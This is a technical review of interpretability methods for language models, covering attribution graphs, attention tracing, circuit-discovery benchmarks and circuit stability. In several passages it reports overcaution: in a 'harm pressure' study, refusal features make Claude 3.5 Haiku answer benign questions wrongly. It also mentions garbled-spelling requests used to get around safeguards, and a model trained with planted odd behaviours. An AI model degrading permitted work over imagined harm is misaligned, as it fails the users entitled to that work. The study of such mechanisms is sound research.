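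Interpreting the graph takes a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the unsuccessful graphs take as long to read, each good explanation takes more than a working day on average. The published case studies come from the successful quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample shaped by the limitations of their tools.

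A missing feature can also be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line ending with that word. For example, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the preceding line break. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

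Open tools have since made the method available for other models. Anthropic released a library for popular open-weights models in May 2025, and *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes it. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Users of these tools still need a trained transcoder for the model they want to study.

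### Testing a graph in the original model

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku itself and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento", so it uses the state as an intermediate step.

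Some of these checks are more informative than others. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention frozen during their interventions, which almost guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the graph. A more informative check is whether later features and the output respond as predicted. Researchers often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the answer changes, and they typically report the layer range with the largest effect. Such results are good evidence that a path exists, but weaker evidence that it is as strong as the graph shows.

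In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removal. They also applied the same disturbances to the original model and the frozen replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed activations better.

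### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". Their graph of this completion has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. It doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word, because they hold the attention pattern constant when they calculate the graph. They found many prompts where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

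Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head's attention score multiplies a query by a key, so if both tokens' activations are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

attention score = sum over *i* and *j* of (query feature *i*) × (key feature *j*) × (the head's weight for that pair) + bias and error terms

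For "Aunt Sally", the important pairs matched features at the second "Aunt" with features at "Sally" for names and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle feature in the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku began to predict generic aunt names.

The researchers also have to know which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer and tracing only from one layer to the next, so each route passes through at most one head, but they lose the transcoders' linear treatment of MLP layers.

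Ranking the feature pairs adds more work, since a single head has 10,000 of them when 100 features are active at each of two tokens. The method also explains the attention scores but only partly explains how tokens compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects.

### How a harmful request changes the answer

A study of "harm pressure" shows what researchers can see once the graph includes attention. In *Circuits Updates – November 2025*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

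Kamath and colleagues had already found heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature and carry the matching letter forward. Goel and colleagues used this feature to test three explanations:

- Haiku might no longer recognise the right answer. But the feature was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in 93% of cases.
- The heads might select the right answer and a later layer might reverse it. But the heads themselves often attended more to the wrong answer.
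- Features related to refusal might interfere with the heads. This explanation fitted.

Suppressing a single feature, which is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. The feature interacted with features that detect harmful phrases, rather than directly with the "correct answer" feature, and this lowered the attention scores until the right and wrong answers received similar attention. An accuracy near 50% is more consistent with this account than with the model always picking the wrong answer, which would bring accuracy close to zero.

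The mechanism is less localized than it appears from the 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right answer did not reliably restore accuracy, although strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm with several features spread over many layers. Reconstruction errors also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not fully explain. A frozen-attention graph would have held the attention patterns fixed and left out the interaction behind the wrong answers.

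### Error nodes and substitute mechanisms

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backwards stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software in deliberately garbled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph included the features behind the refusal but not how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this, and the same is likely true for many inputs that people write to get around a model's safeguards.

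A transcoder can also reconstruct an activation well but compute it differently than the original model does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which reach the same result by different steps. Error nodes don't show this difference because they capture only reconstruction error.

Cross-layer transcoders have a particular reason to do this. Their sparsity penalty for one feature is

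penalty = λ × tanh(*c* × length of all its output weights together × activation)

Suppose the expression inside tanh is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, giving a penalty of 0.96λ. If the feature writes equally strongly to a second layer, the combined length grows by a factor of √2 and the penalty rises by 0.03λ, to 0.99λ. A separate feature for the second layer would add 0.96λ, about 30 times as much. Training therefore favours an early feature that writes the final result directly over a chain of features that computes it step by step.

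*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed this in a small model that computes a logical function by a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. If this happened on the Dallas prompt, the graph would show "Dallas" linked directly to "Austin", and a researcher might conclude that Haiku had memorised the answer.

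Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in their 18-layer model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from single-layer transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders merged these into features in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But Copenhagen and Denmark features in the original chain had reinforced each other, and the merged graph no longer showed this interaction. Comparing both kinds of transcoder on the same prompt can reveal such discrepancies, but it requires training a second set.

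### Redundant paths in a graph

Attribution graphs can show paths that single-component patching misses, because an edge measures what a feature adds in the intact run and doesn't depend on how the rest of the model would respond to the feature's removal. Suppose two paths each add 3 to the input of the "say Austin" feature, and the model gives the right answer whenever that input is above 2. Removing either path leaves the answer unchanged, but the graph shows both edges at 3.

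Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths on almost every prompt. Besides the route through Texas, the Dallas graph has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin". They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to show odd behaviors, such as recommending chocolate in recipes. Features for these behaviors promoted the answer "Chocolate", but several paths that did not depend on those features promoted it more strongly.

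Parallel paths can also do different parts of a calculation. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path works out the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum, and the model needs both to get 95. To tell redundant paths from complementary ones, researchers have to remove the paths separately and together.

The graph still leaves out dormant backups because it includes only active features. This omission matters even without ablation. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits the suppression that allows Haiku to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". They also suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on, which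 is close to what conditional co-ablation does for heads.

Freezing attention also hides backup heads. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to stop Haiku from copying the name. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads, so they suspect the Hydra effect, in which other heads compensate for the ones that were changed. With attention frozen, a small group of heads can therefore look sufficient even when the model would compensate for their loss if it ran freely.

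A researcher could directly test whether tracing finds backup heads on the John and Mary task, where Wang and colleagues identified eight. This would involve tracing the intact model, removing the name mover heads, tracing the model again, and counting how many of the eight appear in each graph.

### Reading the weights instead of the prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so even a perfect graph cannot reveal a mechanism that the prompt doesn't activate. The weights between features, called "virtual weights", don't depend on the prompt, so in principle researchers could read them and find every mechanism at once. But millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Connections that do nothing useful, or that make predictions worse, are called interference weights.

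Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied them in a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs produced about 331 million virtual weights. They judged each weight by two measures:

- Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output distribution.
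- Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight.

A weight's size was a poor guide to its effect. After the token "IN", the largest direct weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight was about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, because other paths counteract it. For a feature that detects line breaks, the weights that mattered most were negative ones from other kinds of blank space. The feature had seemed to depend mainly on a token's position in the text, but the position signals arriving through attention almost exactly cancelled the direct ones.

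Many virtual weights can be removed with little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised it by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Far too many weights remain to read. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Preserving 99% would take 13.6% of the virtual weights, or about 45 million.

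Finding the helpful weights also takes a lot of compute. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so even the sign of a weight's average effect is uncertain without a lot of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to measure a sample of weights, and thought measuring every weight would take too much compute, even in a one-layer model. They doubt that ranking the weights better would help much, and think researchers need a different set of components in which fewer connections matter.

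## Comparing methods: benchmarks, agreement and stability

Researchers can now choose among more than a dozen methods for locating a behaviour, but nobody knows the correct circuits in real language models. They can still compare the methods by running them all on the same tasks and scoring the circuits they return. They can also train small models whose circuit they know in advance, or repeat one search with slightly different prompts to see whether the circuit stays the same.

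### The MIB benchmark

The largest common test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. One track compares methods for finding circuits. The other compares ways of finding a single concept, such as the carried 1 in an addition, inside an activation. Both tracks use four tasks:

- John and Mary sentences
- Sums and differences of numbers with up to two digits
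- Multiple-choice questions about colours, with the answer stated in the prompt
- School science questions, also multiple-choice, in an easy and a harder set

The concept track adds a task on facts about cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. They test each language model only on tasks it does well, so they test GPT-2 small only on the John and Mary task.

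In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. Mueller and colleagues corrupt everything outside the circuit and compute

faithfulness = [score(circuit) − score(all corrupted)] / [score(full model) − score(all corrupted)]

They then plot faithfulness against circuit size and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, and 0 is perfect.

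Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the fully corrupted model has 0. A circuit without the negative name mover heads might reach 7, which is a faithfulness of 2. That raises the CPR but worsens the CMD. Such circuits are evidently common, because EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.70 on the John and Mary task in Gemma, where the full model would score 1.

These are the CMD scores for the John and Mary task. The last column is for the model with the known circuit, and gives the probability that a true edge ranks above a false one:

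| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 0.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
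| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended prompts had the best average over all tasks on both scores. Exact patching came first on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, did worse than every gradient method on Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had to use fewer prompts because exact patching is so slow, and it measures the effect of corrupting each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of corrupting thousands together. The benchmark can't separate these two explanations. If the number of prompts was the main problem, exact patching did poorly in these cases because it needs so much compute.

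Limits on run time and memory also determined which methods the benchmark compared. Mueller and colleagues left out runs that would take more than a week, and for the larger models, mask training did not fit in the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. For Gemma and Llama, the benchmark therefore ranks only methods that need little compute, and cannot show what a slower method would have found.

### What the circuit scores reward

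Mueller and colleagues measure both areas on a linear scale of circuit size, so circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the score. Researchers usually interpret much smaller circuits, such as ACDC's circuit for year ranges, which had 0.2% of the edges in GPT-2 small. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's performance below about 3% of the edges and matched the model perfectly above that, its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's on GPT-2 small.

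A method can therefore do well on MIB and still return poor small circuits. On their copying task, Makou and colleagues gave EAP-IG the same number of edges as ACDC, roughly 3% to 9% of the model's total. For the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so its top-ranked edges may not form a connected path from input to output.

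Neither score rewards completeness. Suppose a model with 10,000 edges has two redundant paths of 100 edges each. A method that ranks one whole path first has a perfectly faithful circuit at 1% of the edges, and neither score would get worse if it ranked the other path last. A method that mixes the edges of both paths in its ranking may need 2% of the edges before either path works. Its CMD would then be up to 0.01 worse, even though its first 200 edges contain the whole mechanism.

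Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic completeness score for the four language models. Removing a circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears doesn't show whether the circuit is complete, because removing only part of it is often enough to ruin performance. To assess completeness, they rely instead on the model whose circuit is known, where missing edges lower the ranking score.

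### Dictionary features against raw activations

The concept track starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks the model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1, and that certain features hold the carry. The researcher replaces the values of those features with their values from "30 + 47", which needs no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. For most tasks, the score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

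Distributed alignment search trains a set of directions specifically to pass this test. The alternatives start from ready-made units and only learn which of them to swap. The units can be the raw entries of the activation vector or features from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries. Averaged over layers, the results included:

| Model and concept | Alignment search | Raw entries | Dictionary features | Whole vector |
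|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, position of the right option (colours) | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Llama, position of the right option (colours) | 78 | 57 | 56 | 49 |
| Gemma, continent of a city | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Llama, continent of a city | 69 | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| Llama, carried 1 | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |

Alignment search generally did best, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its directions from the hypothesis. Dictionary features were mostly no better than the raw entries, which need no training. Mueller and colleagues call these entries neurons, but they are positions in the residual stream, so the result is not evidence about the MLP neurons that Cammarata and others have found easy to interpret.

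Part of the gap may come from the reconstruction error. When Mueller and colleagues swapped dictionary features, they left the error at its value from the original prompt, so any part of the concept stored there stayed unchanged. This disadvantage seems fair in a test of localization, since a search over features would miss the same part. But the track, like probing, tests only concepts that someone has already thought of.

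No method found the carried 1 in Gemma, where all the results were around chance. The model may add numbers without any such variable, or may store it in a form that none of these methods can isolate.

### Later entries

The BlackboxNLP workshop invited other teams to compete on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new circuit methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a trained mask. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, the combined method reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. The team submitted results only for GPT-2 small and Qwen, the two smallest language models in the benchmark.

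Another team resampled the prompts many times and dropped edges whose average effect changed sign between samples. This method's CMD was equal to or slightly better than EAP-IG's on most tasks, but it was worse on Llama's colour questions, at 0.45 compared with 0.14. Arad and colleagues suggest that the filter may suppress components with strong but inconsistent effects. If so, it improves the average by removing mechanisms that matter on only some prompts.

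Arad and colleagues found that the best method depends on the score used, but they did not compare running times. GIM's results showed that a method can score highly on faithfulness while estimating isolated effects poorly, so a researcher choosing from the leaderboard needs to know which of the two matters.

In the concept track, one team added a nonlinear function to alignment search. In Llama, accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can "find" a concept that the model doesn't have, so the higher scores are weaker evidence about the model than they seem.

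### Models with a planted circuit

The known-circuit model in MIB follows the approach of *InterpBench*, in which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits they had chosen. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a short program that a tool called Tracr can compile into a transformer. Compiling the program directly also produces a transformer with a known circuit, but most of its weights are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a trained model. The remaining transformer has a simplified version of the John and Mary circuit.

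Gupta and colleagues assign each step of the program to a component of the new model and train with three objectives:

- The model must give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- When they replace an assigned component's activation with its value from another input, the output must change exactly as it would if they made the same replacement in the program.
- When they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output must not change.

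They added the third objective. Without it, a model could satisfy the other two while unassigned components did part of the computation. They trained their main models until both kinds of replacement gave the required output every time on held-out inputs, which usually took one to eight hours per model on a single GPU.

In the planted John and Mary circuit, one head detects the repeated name and an S-inhibition head passes this information to a name mover head, which raises the score of every name except the repeated one. The circuit has none of the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

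The training also discourages backups outside any planted circuit. If an unassigned head could take over when the name mover receives the wrong signal, the model would keep its original answer after a replacement in the name mover. The program predicts a different answer, so training would penalise this. Redundancy could survive only if the program computed the same thing twice. A high score on such models is therefore good evidence that a method finds chains of necessary steps, but little evidence about whether it finds redundant ones.

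Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC clearly beat a mask-training method that works on whole components, EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, and plain edge attribution patching did poorly. But on MIB's version of the John and Mary model, plain edge attribution patching did about as well as EAP-IG with blended prompts, so the ranking of the methods evidently depends on the planted circuit. Each model also performs only one task, which gives it too few features for superposition, so researchers can't use these models to test how well a method handles components that serve many purposes.

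### The same method on new prompts

A method that finds a real mechanism should find it again with a new set of similar prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested this for EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. An edge's effect often varied between prompts by about half its average size. For edge attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average, so the linear estimate adds noise to effects that already differ between prompts. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty in an edge's average effect to about a tenth of that effect. The remaining uncertainty hardly matters for the strongest edges, but it is enough to move edges near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

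Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each. They measured the overlap of two circuits with the Jaccard index:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

The average overlap was 0.56. Two 25-edge circuits with this overlap share about 18 edges. Rewording the prompts gave an average of 0.80, but that figure leaves out subject–verb agreement, which had no reworded prompts, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

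Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On the year-range task in the chat version of Llama, one version of EAP-IG found 28 edges and another found 10. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they matched the full model about equally well, giving a different answer on 19% and 20% of prompts.

On the other two tasks, all the Llama circuits that Méloux and colleagues list for these settings had between 3 and 25 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Some of the instability may therefore come from making circuits so small that they barely do the task, and larger circuits might agree more.

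Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much the circuits overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This takes little compute with EAP-IG if researchers save the scores for each prompt, because the method averages those scores and they can be resampled without running the model again. ACDC would need a new search for each of the 100 datasets.

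In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced the variation by changing how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step and adds up the results, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change. CEAP therefore gives little weight to a large gradient at a step where the activation barely changes. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first step and by 1 in the second, with gradients of 0.1 and 0.9. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, while CEAP gives 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2.

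Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, at about the same faithfulness and the same compute.

Small denominators can give a circuit with excellent average faithfulness a terrible value on a single prompt. Suppose the full model's preference for the right answer changes by only 0.01 between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the circuit's changes by 0.11. The circuit is off by 0.1, but its faithfulness, the ratio of the two changes, is 11. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme values came from small denominators like this, so an extreme value is poor evidence that the circuit lacks something on that prompt.

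### Different circuits for different inputs

When a search finds different circuits for two kinds of input, the model may have a separate mechanism for each, or the search may have found two descriptions of the same mechanism. The overlap between the circuits is not enough to tell which. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, circuits from two runs on equally common tokens had an average overlap of 0.385, and circuits for tokens of different frequency had 0.366, so the circuits differed almost as much when token frequency stayed the same as when it changed.

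Makou and colleagues therefore tested what the edges do. When they added the edges specific to one frequency group to the shared core, the improvement on other groups was 81% to 97% as large as the improvement on that group. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests detected the difference. These results make a single shared mechanism the better explanation for the copying circuits, at least at the level of whole heads and MLP layers.

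Makou and colleagues could see this result only because they kept exactly the edges that ACDC had selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Keeping the extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the tested circuit was much larger than the one in the diagram. The whole extraction took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited how often they could repeat the search.

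Wu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion for changes in sentence structure. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group had almost no overlap with the circuits for the other. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a model may use a different circuit for each template and nobody can test all templates. Training models with very few nonzero weights didn't solve the problem, because circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped more in those models, as did circuits for different templates.

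Near-zero overlap is much stronger evidence than the small gaps that Makou and colleagues explained away. But most of Wu and colleagues' evidence is about which edges the search selects. In the one functional case they report, patching a circuit found on one sentence was meant to encourage a plural verb in another sentence but encouraged a singular one. Adding each template's edges to a shared core, as Makou and colleagues did for token frequency, would show how common such cases are.

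Gemma-2-2B's accuracy gives some support to Sun's families of addition circuits. The model was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by over 20 percentage points, and a model that added the numbers in the same way in either order should do about equally well on both. However, the families are based on a rank correlation across every edge. Most edges presumably have almost no effect, so noise in their ranking could make two circuits look less alike than they are.

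### Tests and guarantees

In 2024 Shi and colleagues proposed statistical hypothesis tests of whether a circuit meets a stated criterion. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Méloux and colleagues note that such a test evaluates a fixed circuit, so it doesn't show whether the search would have found the same one with other prompts.

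*Certified Circuits* (2026) introduces a method that proves a circuit will stay the same if up to a certain number of examples in the dataset change. It builds on randomised smoothing, which here means repeating the search on many random subsets of the examples and counting how often each component appears. When a component's count is too close to decide, the method abstains. The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and did better on unfamiliar data. Every subset needs its own search, so the guarantee takes many times the compute of finding a single circuit, unless the search can reuse scores saved for each example.

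A circuit can meet the stability guarantee and still be incomplete. If a search always drops the same one of two redundant paths, its circuit will pass easily. If it keeps one path on half the subsets and the other on the rest, the method would have to abstain on both, even though every search found a working path. Keeping only the edges that most runs select has the same weakness, but the problem can't have been severe in Makou and colleagues' experiments, where this approach raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

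Voting across repeated runs also discards information about which edges appear together. If one edge appears in a circuit mostly when another is missing, the two may well be substitutes. A researcher could collect such pairs from the saved runs and remove both edges together, which would take a handful of forward passes per prompt instead of a search through all possible pairs.

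## How compute budgets have shaped the published findings

Mueller and colleagues did not run exact patching on the two largest models in their benchmark because it would have taken too long. Published findings are largely concentrated where exact measurements need the fewest runs, namely on small models, short prompts and attention heads. We would expect this pattern if limits like this had shaped research across the field. But small models are also easier to obtain, and short prompts are easier to explain, so other causes could have produced much the same pattern.

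### The same sentences and the same small model

The papers that introduced ACDC, optimal ablation, edge attribution patching, AtP\*, EAP-GP, RelP, the Hessian-vector correction, Guided-AP and conditional co-ablation all test their methods on John and Mary sentences, which are short and come from a few templates. Most of the papers use GPT-2 small.

Compute is a good explanation for why published studies use short prompts. An exact sweep that patches every head at every position takes at least a million times as much compute on a 15,000-token transcript of an AI agent at work as on a 15-token prompt, because there are 1,000 times as many positions to patch and each run processes 1,000 times as many tokens. Google DeepMind lists long chains of thought and agentic behaviour among the things that most existing techniques struggle with. Agents are also hard to study because their behaviour emerges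 over many sampled tokens and tool calls, and no single logit difference captures it.

Compute is a weaker explanation for why researchers study attention heads more than neurons. An exact sweep over the neurons of GPT-2 small takes 256 times as many runs as a sweep over its heads. But at 1,000 runs a second, a neuron sweep over 100 prompt pairs takes only about an hour if the researcher patches each neuron at all positions together. Most people who study heads in this model presumably have enough compute for that.

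A more likely reason is that researchers expected neurons to be unreadable. Cammarata traces this expectation partly to a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He has never seen another such circuit and knows of no other published example. He also blames weak tools, including one that used only the preceding text to classify a neuron's activations. It labeled some activations of a "Titanic" neuron as unrelated when the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next.

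If this history is right, the mistake made research require more compute. Researchers turned from neurons, which Shone and Dunlap point out need no extra training or labels, to dictionaries, which take a lot of compute to train. The timing also suggests that compute was not the main cause. By 2023, attribution patching could estimate the effects of neurons with about as little compute as those of heads, but much of the renewed interest in neurons came in 2026, along with evidence that people could interpret them.

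Compute still limits the study of connections because neurons form far too many pairs to test one by one. This helps explain why circuit searches usually treat a whole MLP layer as one node. Early choices also persist because later researchers use the resulting circuits to evaluate methods. Zhang and Nanda, and later Gong and colleagues, judged methods by which attention heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit they recovered, so methods got no credit for finding neurons.

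### Counting closing brackets

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) state in *Failure by Interference* that compute decided which parts of the models they searched. They studied why language models make mistakes with closing brackets in code. A typical prompt asks for a line that prints the number 691 and ends with "print(str(691", which the model should complete with "))". They tested seven models, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, on prompts that needed one to four closing brackets. All seven were almost perfect with one or two brackets, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

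To find circuits, Rai and colleagues first tried edge attribution patching and similar estimates, but the resulting circuits were not reasonably faithful. They then switched to exact activation patching, and to keep the compute down they patched only attention heads, at each token position. Every feed-forward layer (another name for an MLP layer) stayed in the circuit. For four of the models, a faithfulness of at least 0.9 required this many head positions:

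| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

The first entry shows that one head at one position is enough to close the bracket when all 12 MLP layers are also working normally. It doesn't show how much those layers contribute. Every circuit includes them by assumption, so no result could have shown that one of them was unnecessary.

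The design can identify heads that carry needed information and show that the attention part of a mechanism is spread out. The circuit for three brackets includes 1,264 head positions, an average of almost nine for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The prompts are little more than a dozen tokens long, so the circuit is hardly localized. But the design can't show which MLP layer tracks the open brackets, or whether an MLP layer could take over from a head.

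Compute explains only part of this choice. CodeLlama-7B has over a hundred neurons for every head, so an exact neuron search would have been very large. But it has 32 MLP layers and 1,024 heads, so patching each layer as a whole would have added only about 3% to the number of runs. Rai and colleagues were following the procedure of an earlier study of arithmetic, and convention may have mattered as much as the budget.

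The dashes in the table mark numbers of brackets that the models never closed correctly. Patching starts from prompts that the model answers correctly, so it could not be used here at any compute budget. It therefore found no circuits for these complete failures, which were among the behaviours the researchers most wanted to explain.

Their main analysis did cover neurons, using the logit lens, which needs no patching. This technique converts each component's output at the last token directly into scores for the possible next tokens. To shorten the list, they first kept only neurons whose output weights ranked a closing-bracket token among the 50 most promoted or 50 most suppressed tokens. A neuron that affects the answer only through later layers can easily fail this filter.

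Although this method takes little compute, it revealed a messy mechanism with many parts. In CodeLlama-7B, 852 neurons were at least 70% accurate for exactly one number of brackets, six were that accurate for two, and none for more. Most components promoted wrong numbers of brackets along with the right one. One head in layer 30 was almost always right for all four numbers, better than the full model's average of 96%. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models make mistakes because unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Amplifying the ten most reliable heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%.

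In Pythia-6.9B, only one head ranked in the top five under both the quick logit lens and exact patching. Amplifying that head alone didn't help, but amplifying the other four heads in either top five brought accuracy to about 100%. A researcher who used only one method, even exact patching, would have missed four heads that work equally well. The experiment doesn't show that the unmodified model relies on both sets, since amplifying heads is a different test from removing them.

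### How far the checks reach

Researchers can trust an estimate in a large model only as far as somebody has compared such estimates with exact interventions. For the main methods, the largest models in their developers' comparisons are:

| Method | Largest model compared | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, EAP-IG | GPT-2 small (0.1 billion parameters) | Edges between heads and MLP layers |
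| RelP | Qwen2-7B | Outputs of whole layers |
| Hessian-vector correction | Llama-3.1-8B | Heads |
| AtP\* | Pythia-12B | Neurons and parts of heads, at each position |
| Guided-AP | Qwen3-32B | Neurons, one layer at a time |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) | Selected groups of features |

Researchers check their methods less thoroughly on larger models. On Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues looked for the top components of the entire model, while one of the Guided-AP results on Qwen3-32B is based on ten prompts. Edge methods have the weakest checks because the number of edges grows so quickly. Mueller and colleagues ran exact edge patching on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but they compared the resulting circuits rather than the sizes of the estimated effects.

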